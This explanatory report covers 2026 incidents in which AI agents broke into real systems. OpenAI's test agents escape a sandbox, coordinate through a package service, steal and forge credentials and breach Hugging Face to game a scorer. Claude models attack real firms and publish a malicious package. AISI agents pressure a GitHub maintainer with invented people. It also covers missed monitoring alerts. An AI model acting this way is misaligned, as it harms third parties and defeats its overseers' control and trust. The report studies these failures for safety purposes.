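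The campaign took less than six hours, but accounts differ on whether that includes the original break-in. Google described "an agent-enabled mass credential harvesting campaign in under six hours", as quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* includes the break-in. SiliconANGLE's account has the agents starting after the break-in, which fits Google's wording better. On that reading, the six hours show how fast agents can collect credentials once someone has broken in, but not how fast they can break in themselves.

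The campaign had two sets of victims. One was the organization whose cloud account the attackers took over, which in effect paid for the computers that ran the campaign. The other was the owners of the credentials. Techzine describes these only as third-party credentials, so we can't tell what they opened or why the agents could find them. Credentials that expire within an hour or work only from one machine would have been much less useful to the group, as Drift's token was when the attackers tried it on Okta. The organization that hosted the campaign could have limited what a single account could start and which outside systems it could contact.

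Criminals have harvested passwords with automated scripts for many years, but this operation seems to have taken much less human work. When an agent meets an error that would stop a script, it can read the error and try something else, just as a coding agent may search for a token when a login fails. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". That is an assumption, and using AI to draft a phishing email is very different from using it to run a campaign. This operation was not the first of its kind. Anthropic said in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organizations.

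In the next prominent case, Cathedral, a security startup founded in 2026 by four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, ran its agents against Anthropic under a programme that invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes what Cathedral made public on October 26. The agents got in through other companies' software, which Anthropic used for administration, sales, HR and IT, and reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

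Anthropic confirmed the entry but disputed its importance. It said Cathedral had reached a limited set of business systems, but not customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model). 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Washington Post's coverage, adds that the systems contained contact details for some customers and partners, and basic records of user accounts. The entry therefore exposed Anthropic's employees and some of its business contacts to researchers but not, as far as anyone knows, to criminals.

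The two companies also disagree about how the test went. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, gave up, and turned to the business tools. This is consistent with the 12-hour figure if Cathedral started counting when it changed targets. Anthropic says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules, and not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

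Each side has something to gain. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and government agencies, and investors value it at $1.4 billion. Anthropic would like its customers to see the intrusion as small. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the Washington Post's request and took a position between the two. He said that the researchers had found a significant problem, that every company struggles with outside applications connected to its systems, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

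Neither company has named the software, the flaws or any credential, so it is unclear whether the agents used a stolen token, as the Drift attackers did, or got in without one. Similar controls would have limited the damage in either case. A sales tool should not have access to salary data, and a supplier's software should have only the Slack access its job requires. Anthropic switched off the affected products until their makers had confirmed a fix, which blocked further access through them but did not undo the exposure of data the agents had already read.

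A company can set limits and decide which actions need a person's approval only for its own agents. The only checks left against Cathedral's agents, or those in Google's report, were on the systems the agents tried to enter, and a criminal group has no reason to add its own.

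## What happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, and the agents escaped the sandbox meant to contain them. They took passwords, tokens and keys from Hugging Face's live systems and used them to get further in. For a week after Hugging Face shut them out, neither company knew whose agents they were.

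Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16, when the company still didn't know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI acknowledged its part on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026) and published a long technical report on August 26. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released its own findings the same day, after two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

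The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI switched off the safety classifiers that normally block hacking to measure the most its models could do. The break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and a research model that it never meant to release. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to the research model.

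The agents had no direct internet connection. They could install software packages only through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran on its own network and that could reach the internet.

### A shared login

OpenAI gave many of its test workloads the same Artifactory login so that their agents could fetch software packages, but the login also let them upload files. On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents began leaving notes too, and within weeks they had turned the package service into a working message board. OpenAI notes that this took no hacking, since the agents used only the permissions that the login gave them.

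Separate logins would have made it easier to see which agent wrote what, but they might not have stopped the agents from communicating. METR found that a later message board needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages, because Artifactory isn't designed to hide one user's activity from another.

On June 26, agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory that let them use the shared login to gain administrator rights. They used these rights to create administrator accounts and run their own commands on the service, until their activity overloaded it on July 4. OpenAI took the service offline the next day and revoked the agents' credentials. It then rebuilt the service, stopped giving the shared login to new workloads, and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Testing resumed on July 7.

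The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't have June's administrator rights, which were lost with the old server. Less than three days after the rebuilt service came back, they had reached the internet through other flaws and set up a new message board using requests that the service accepted without a login.

OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents had the old message board and unauthorized internet access, which probably explains why its agents were so quick to look for both again. Revoking the login could not remove what the model had already learned about the possible uses of a package service.

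### Tokens left in public

On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. The tokens still worked and let anyone who had them upload material under the users' names. GitGuardian's figures for GitHub suggest this kind of exposure is common. Hugging Face had issued the tokens and was hosting the dataset, so it was well placed to find and cancel them first.

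METR mentions only two working credentials at this point. OpenAI's figure is probably more accurate, because it is specific and METR's team had to rely on AI agents to read most of the evidence. The difference hardly matters, since a single working token is enough to upload a dataset.

A person could have obtained much the same access by opening an account. Agents tried to open accounts too, but OpenAI told METR that it had seen no attempt succeed, and Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots. The exposed tokens therefore let the agents bypass a check that would not have delayed a human attacker for long.

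The agent that found the tokens posted them on the message board, where agents working on other tasks could find them. The board was important to the attack because it let hundreds of agents use each discovery, including agents that started later. In properly isolated tests, only the agent that finds a credential can use it, and the credential is lost when the run ends.

By July 9, agents had also found an exposed login for a user's account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and used the account to store stolen credentials and other files. OpenAI says its agents entered four accounts on four outside services during the incident, and that they only read data in two of those accounts. The agents also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had put online without requiring a login. Modal says that its own platform was not breached and that its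 customers remained isolated from one another.

OpenAI's agents had used exposed Hugging Face tokens before the July break-in. On May 13, an agent used one to look for a missing file, and on May 26 agents used six more to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence connecting the May 26 activity to the break-in, but that activity shows that agents treated tokens they found in public as theirs to use well before anyone noticed an attack.

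### Production secrets at Hugging Face

Hugging Face automatically processes uploaded datasets on servers called workers. On July 11, agents uploaded malicious datasets that exploited flaws in this processing. The first secrets came from a worker's environment variables. Later that day, agents were running their own commands on workers, and they eventually did so on 41 of them.

Each credential they found tended to lead to others. OpenAI traces several of these steps:

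| Credential taken from Hugging Face | What it opened |
|---|---|
| The service-account token of a worker | A secret for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters (groups of servers managed together) |
| The secret for that access tool | A list of about 54 destinations, and an administrator's view of a cluster |
| A key for the company's VPN, its private network | Systems that accept connections only from inside, including the source code |
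| A key for the code-hosting service | Private code repositories, four of which the agents downloaded |
| Signing material for the storage service | A 731 MB private file in a user's account |

The agents also collected database passwords, tokens for the company's chat system and dozens of API keys for other companies' services. A worker that prepares datasets for display needs none of these. The agents could get them because the worker's identity could read secrets meant for other programs, and because some of those secrets had very broad scopes. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of a later account by the company, describes one shared credential with full administrator rights over a cluster.

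Narrowly scoped credentials could have limited the intrusion, as they did on one worker. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent broke into that machine and obtained temporary credentials, which let it read information about the machine and the program running there. The agent was as capable as before, but the system refused when it tried to list the rest of the cluster or read the cluster's secrets, because its credentials didn't cover those actions.

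Elsewhere, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running commands on one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events, but Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. Frequent failures do little to slow an attack when each takes an agent a few seconds and hundreds of other agents are trying something else. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that 700 of them joined the attack.

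The attack also weakened for reasons unrelated to security when a large share of the agents, including those coordinating the rest, stopped running at the same moment around 01:30 UTC on July 12. METR doesn't know why they stopped. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the attack's weekend timing had helped the agents.

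The known damage was limited. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models, public datasets or published software packages. The agents did read private data, and they copied some of it into public datasets, partly encrypted. They also made a change in a private code repository and proposed merging it, but it never reached the live product. Fortune reports that every destructive request they sent to a cloud service used a mode that only simulates the result. Hugging Face still had to replace its credentials and rebuild servers, and it advised all its users to replace their tokens.

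Hugging Face's investigators first tried to have commercial AI models read the attack logs, but the models refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone planning one. The investigators then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on the company's own servers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

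### The signing key

A signing key is more dangerous to lose than a password because its holder can make new credentials that a service will accept as genuine. On July 13, agents used another unknown flaw to take the signing key of OpenAI's rebuilt Artifactory and made themselves an administrator token. They left the key material, along with code for forging tokens, in a part of the service readable without a login.

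Six days later, agents in a separate test found the key. They ran on a different research model, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face and came from the same family as Astra, a model OpenAI was then preparing to release. The agents used the key to make a new administrator token. Artifactory accepted the token because OpenAI didn't yet know of the theft and hadn't replaced the key.

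In the PocketOS case, the agent found a token a person had stored in a file. Here, one group of agents stole a credential and another inherited it, without any person storing or granting it. An inventory of the access OpenAI had given the second model would not have included it. Deleting the forged accounts wouldn't have solved the problem, because anyone with the key could make more.

Also on July 19, agents gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI's account is somewhat unclear about how much of this resulted from the signing key and how much from a separate flaw that agents exploited the same day. OpenAI says the attacks on its own systems didn't contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had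 created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had been using for messages.

### The warnings

OpenAI had three chances to notice the problem before its agents reached Hugging Face. It stopped the tests only after an alert on July 19, when the break-in was already over.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents on the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders of incident response still didn't know about the board |
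| June 27 | A monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | After the outage, responders found an unauthorized account and signs of an administrator-level break-in | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and resumed testing two days later |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual requests connected with Artifactory's credentials | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

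The response to the June 27 warning is the hardest to excuse. The responders knew which test was responsible and that its agents were communicating and using Artifactory to reach other parts of the network. If a human contractor had done the same, somebody would surely have asked why. But the agents were taking a test that was supposed to produce hacking.

On July 5, the responders dealt with the flaw and the stolen rights, much as they would after an ordinary intrusion. They don't seem to have asked whether the same models would try again. The people in charge a week later apparently never learned what the June responders had found out about the message board.

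When OpenAI first heard of the break-in, it didn't connect it with its own agents. On July 17, after reading Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had accessed any OpenAI data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. The matching credentials were the companies' first strong evidence that they were investigating the same incident.

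OpenAI writes in its technical report that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company writes in a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that these signals should have led to one.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI says the agents broke in because they were trying to cheat on the test. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents mostly did the tasks they could do, and looked for another way when they were stuck.

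Some of the tasks were probably impossible to solve by the intended route. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators put that share at 30–40%, yet only 22% of the tasks had not been solved by any model. Both figures can be right if models had solved some of the tasks by routes that the test was not supposed to allow.

This fits the pattern in smaller incidents, where a missing login or file led an agent to search for a credential. OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to join the message board. For this test, it had let some of them use far more computation than its customers can buy.

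METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, in the hope of fooling it, and less to steal answers. Within hours of finding each other, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI gives a similar explanation for the attack in its blog post, although its July statement had described models "hyperfocused on finding a solution".

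OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not make this check, so the agents could have received full marks without the break-in by submitting the flags they already had.

Training had encouraged this kind of behaviour. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds at a task. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received the reward. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this sort of probing had become more frequent during the run.

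Many agents recognized that they were going too far. While discussing the use of a leaked token against Hugging Face, one reasoned that "This is arguably unauthorized", then added "Yet goal solution". Another stopped because it thought it should not harm real systems. A different agent then posted the word GO on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the agent that had stopped took this as authorization and continued. Nobody with the right to permit an attack on Hugging Face had approved it. When agents accept permission from each other, one can talk another out of its objections without having any more authority.

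Few agents refused. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, METR found that more than 90% joined in. One agent that refused called the activity "clearly unethical". Others objected to some tactics while accepting much worse ones. For example, when one agent proposed sending a polite email to a dataset's owner, another rejected the idea as social engineering.

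These quotations are better evidence than the PocketOS agent's confession, because the agents wrote them before acting. However, METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. METR noticed no deliberate deception in the model's analysis but says it couldn't rule it out.

### The dispute over blame

The first headlines said OpenAI's models had gone rogue. Several critics thought this wording suited OpenAI. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected that "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argued that the company neglected basic engineering that could have prevented the incident completely, and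 that talk of autonomous models lets it avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful.

Cools also argued that the system had followed the instructions in its prompt. METR's findings make that hard to accept, because the prompt told each agent to use only one specified weakness in one piece of software and warned that any other approach would fail. No person chose Hugging Face as a target. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the same newspaper that the attack showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in hacking by a language model.

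In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, accepts the word "rogue" for behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, as long as the word doesn't imply that the model had malicious goals of its own. This position fits the evidence better. Hobbhahn still holds OpenAI responsible: "You're building the AI. You have to be able to contain it."

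Khlaaf's point about engineering is strongest when applied to the network connection. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta and considers this kind of testing normal, suggested that OpenAI should have cut the test environment off from the outside world. Agents can't use an unknown flaw in a package service to reach Hugging Face if the service has no route to the internet. OpenAI blocked outbound traffic from these workloads on July 20 and then removed Artifactory from the environment, so isolating it was possible, even if doing so made some research slower. It is harder to say whether basic precautions would also have protected OpenAI's internal systems, where the agents kept finding unknown flaws.

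OpenAI said little at first. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models", without blaming the models in that sentence (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Two days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was still going on (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. But his co-founder Thomas Wolf said OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face to take responsibility, according to Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*

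OpenAI responded most fully on August 26, when it conceded much of what its critics had said. It wrote that "this incident should never have occurred" and that weaknesses in how it handled early warnings had contributed to it. It also acknowledged that it had not extended its strongest safeguards to all internal tests. It says these safeguards would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, and that its production settings make such behaviour far rarer. The technical report is more defensive in places, and attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

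That description is hard to reconcile with the company's own timeline. Agents had been using the message board since May, had used exposed Hugging Face tokens twice that month, and had taken over Artifactory in June. The models found the flaws and chose the target, but OpenAI's staff decided to let the test continue on June 27 and to restart it on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, and that other states have asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

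## What did Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute find in their own tests?

Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during four hacking exercises. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, caught agents trying to trick a software developer into accepting malicious code. The agents in both cases already had internet access, by mistake at Anthropic and by design at AISI, whereas OpenAI's agents needed an unknown software flaw to get online.

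### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The review began on July 23, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day after finding suspicious transcripts. By the next day it had identified three incidents across six runs. By the end of the month, Anthropic had reached two victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) followed on September 9 with more detail and a different explanation.

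In each incident, the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise built by Irregular, an outside company. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompt also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company whose name nearly matched a real one. In four runs, it failed to get the flag from the simulated target, came across the real company online, and mistook it for part of the exercise. It obtained credentials for the company's application and infrastructure, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded all users' email addresses, read private data and deleted a user's account. It recognized in all four runs that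 the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

Claude Mythos 5 treated the whole internet as a simulation. It published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting a fictional company's machines to install it. Fifteen real systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One company's scanner leaked credentials to the model, which used them to enter the company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The model was preparing another package when its session ran out of time.

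Publishing the package had taken most of the session. The model needed an account, and at one point it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. In July, Anthropic wrote that a human participant who had to go to these lengths would probably have realized that this was no longer just an exercise. Mythos 5 had considered that possibility early on, writing that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

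The third incident involved an internal research model that Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target was set to run for only 24 hours, so it shut down partway through the exercise. The model searched for the target, reached the internet, and tested whether what it saw was real. It concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet and that neighbouring systems were targets for other contestants. It used passwords and access tokens to get into one of them, where it downloaded files and installed a remote-control program. Eventually it recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope, and stopped on its own.

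In September, Anthropic raised its count to four incidents in seven runs. Its first search had relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts, including one from January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked an outside party. That model had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to quit, but the command for ending the task didn't work, and seven later attempts also failed. It then got into a stranger's machine, found a password in a file, and used it to gain administrator access. It collected more credentials and read one person's personal information before it used up its computing allowance.

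Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as serious. A day after publishing the September account, it corrected two details. The harmful package had been available for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and the internal model had entered one neighbouring system, not several.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic doesn't say in how many of those runs the connection was open, or in how many the model was stuck and had a reason to look elsewhere, so the figure doesn't measure how often a Claude model attacks strangers when it gets the chance.

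### From an operational failure to a failure of alignment

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" because the models had been misinformed. The harness is the software that runs the model during a test. Anthropic argued that a model told it has no internet access can "arguably reasonably" assume that any access it finds is part of the simulation. It was also encouraged that its newest model had stopped when it realized it was not in a simulation.

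In its September account, Anthropic withdraws much of this. It writes that it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based only on what the models said they believed. It now identifies two alignment failures, meaning that the models themselves behaved in ways Anthropic didn't intend. The first is biased reasoning, which is interpreting evidence selectively to justify what one is already doing. The second is recklessness, which is continuing a task even when this could cause harm.

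The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed the results of the model's tool calls, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described its evidence that way in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognize the real internet, but it rarely did so while working on its task.

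Anthropic then tested whether the mistaken belief had caused the attack. It replayed the transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, altered the evidence, and let the model continue. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the model said it was real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, the same share as before. That share should have fallen if the model had attacked only because it thought nothing was real.

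After reading an explicit statement that the machine it was contacting was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. This is somewhat reassuring, but real systems don't usually come with such a statement.

The model also became less likely to admit that its actions might affect real systems as it carried out its plan. When Anthropic paused the transcript shortly after the model had committed to the plan and asked about this, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility. By the 250th of almost 1,900 actions, only about 15% did. Asking in a note described as private raised the rate of such admissions from 13% to 27%, which suggests that the model was less open with people who might be supervising it.

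Reminders similarly became less effective after a few turns. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when this was the most recent message, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the message. A rule given once at the start of a long session may have very little effect by the end.

The internal model's decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But if a model that continues once is likely to keep going, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

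Giving the model a way out of the task made more difference. Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then quit every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to quit in January, but its quit command was broken. This suggests that giving agents a working way to report that a task can't be done is an easy precaution for anyone who deploys them.

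The problem with Opus 4.7 was that it claimed authorization it didn't have. When asked during the attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, but it also said 75% of the time that it was authorized to access the system. When Anthropic asked who had given it permission, it always conceded that nobody had. Adding a record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference to how often it continued the attack. When a notice on the company's system said that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which it continued fell from about 69% to 23%, and those were mostly limited to reading. A firmer message from the user cut the share to zero.

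Stopping the three models required different fixes. Correcting only the false statement about the internet would not have stopped Opus 4.7, which had identified the company as real and treated being able to reach it as permission.

Some of Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. Tools meant to translate a model's internal activity into words suggested that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down, but Anthropic considers this inconclusive because the tools can produce false descriptions. Anthropic also used AI models to classify most of the answers in its experiments, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage.

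Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning, but it now says it was a mistake to leave one type of exercise out of the released model's training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic suspected that these exercises made the model lazy, and its staff found the other version much more usable, so it released that one. In a later comparison, a version trained on more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, while the released model averaged about 4.1.

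The July explanation was partly right. Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. But closing the connection fixes only the operational failure, and a model that explains away evidence will do so again wherever someone has left another gap. Anthropic has given METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's agents, wide access for an independent inquiry.

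### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

Two days after Anthropic stopped its hacking tests, a similar problem began at AISI. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. Between July 25 and July 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

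AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, to let them download tools and to match what a human attacker would have. It had also switched off the developers' anti-hacking classifiers. The agents had a challenge to solve, such as retrieving a protected piece of data. AISI hadn't told them to limit their use of the internet or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions.

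In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt also misled agents into believing that they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope. The mistake can't fully explain the misbehaviour, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. According to Digital Health Insights, AISI can't confirm that the mistake made the behaviour worse, and the difficulty of the task may have been enough to cause it.

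In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent apparently mistook a public software project on GitHub for part of the exercise. It proposed a malicious change, then invented people to vouch for the change and pressure the maintainer into accepting it. SC Media reports that Sinan Can Demir, who had no part in the exercise, warned the maintainer, and that the agent used a second account to try to discredit him. The maintainer refused the change.

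AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, though it says some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances. In one case from the technical report, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), a suspicious outsider ran the malicious code in a sandbox, and the agent briefly had access to that sandbox. If this person had run the code on an ordinary computer, the agent might have reached any credentials stored there. AISI acknowledges that several attempts failed because people were alert, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped those attempts.

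The agents also passed access to one another. One posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these accounts. Something similar happened with the stolen signing key at OpenAI, which agents in a separate test picked up six days after the theft. In both cases, ending the first agent's run did not cancel the access it had left behind.

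AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of July 28. Staff ended all the runs within an hour, but by then the activity had been going on for three days. Nobody had set up monitoring of the agents as they worked. AISI has since begun scanning about 40,000 earlier runs for similar behaviour.

Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that AISI had allowed open internet access and disabled the classifiers. AISI largely accepts the criticism of its setup, and says it didn't reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved. But the setup doesn't fully explain what happened. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%), which suggests that the choice of model also mattered a good deal.

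On October 23, AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of AISI's test. The model often argued, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems, though less prominently.

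The original transcripts contain the same kind of argument. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's correct conclusion that it was probably 2026 and that "GitHub is genuinely real". The agent still seems to have decided that the developers on GitHub were part of the exercise, and continued on that basis. In Anthropic's test, by contrast, Mythos 5 had taken the year 2026 as a sign that everything was staged.

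Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model's actions affected real people and organisations, and notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic considers the model's behaviour severe.

### Open by mistake, open by design, or closed

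The three organisations had given their agents different starting conditions:

| | Internet access | Instructions about limits | How the activity came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed, except through a package service that the agents broke through | Use one specified weakness and no other approach | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI connected it with its own agents a week later |
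| Anthropic | Open by mistake | A false statement that there was no internet, and no list of forbidden systems | Anthropic searched old transcripts, up to seven months after the event |
| AISI | Open by design | None against using the internet freely or deceiving people | General security monitoring raised an alert after three days |

A properly closed network would have prevented the incidents at Anthropic and AISI. But OpenAI's case shows that closing a network helps only if the network can withstand an agent that searches for weaknesses for days, and most test environments were not built to do that.

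The comparison also weakens the idea that false or missing instructions caused the attacks. Anthropic suggested in July that its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. But OpenAI's prompt did set a clear limit, and hundreds of agents ignored it. AISI does not mention any false statement that internet access was unavailable, yet Mythos 5 still concluded that real people were part of a game. Better instructions are worth having, since they stopped Opus 4.7 in the replays, but these cases give little reason to rely on them alone.

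AISI could have acted sooner than Anthropic because it knew its agents were online and could have monitored where they went. Anthropic didn't know its agents were online, which is probably why an intrusion from January went undetected until August. Wrongly believing that an agent lacks access can be more dangerous than giving it broad access and monitoring it, because the mistaken belief removes the reason to check.

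### What the reduced safeguards mean for ordinary products

Attacks were more likely in these tests than in ordinary use because the agents had been asked to hack something, some of their tasks were impossible, and nothing was in place to block dangerous actions. Mythos 5's 21% result in AISI's test therefore does not estimate how often a customer's coding agent would attack a stranger. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack, and says the classifiers on its public models would have blocked the three main incidents. AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

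The missing safeguards explain why nothing interrupted the agents, but not why the agents chose to attack. In Anthropic's first three incidents, the models had kept their safety training. Two of them, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, were production models rather than versions trained to comply with any request. A customer who uses such a model gets an extra layer of protection around it, but the model may still tend to treat systems it can reach as permitted, or to explain away inconvenient evidence.

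Classifiers that look for hacking are also a poor match for many of the failures that ordinary users have reported. The PocketOS agent, which ran on the released version of Opus 4.6, wasn't hacking when it deleted the company's data. Like the early version of that model in January, it ran into an obstacle and used a credential it found in a file.

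## What can testing before release show about how an agent will use its access?

Testing before release can show that a model sometimes misuses its access, and how often it does so in the situations the testers set up, but it is a poor guide to situations they didn't think of. Claude Opus 4.6 did well in Anthropic's tests of destructive behaviour, then deleted PocketOS's production data eleven weeks after its release.

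### What the tests measure

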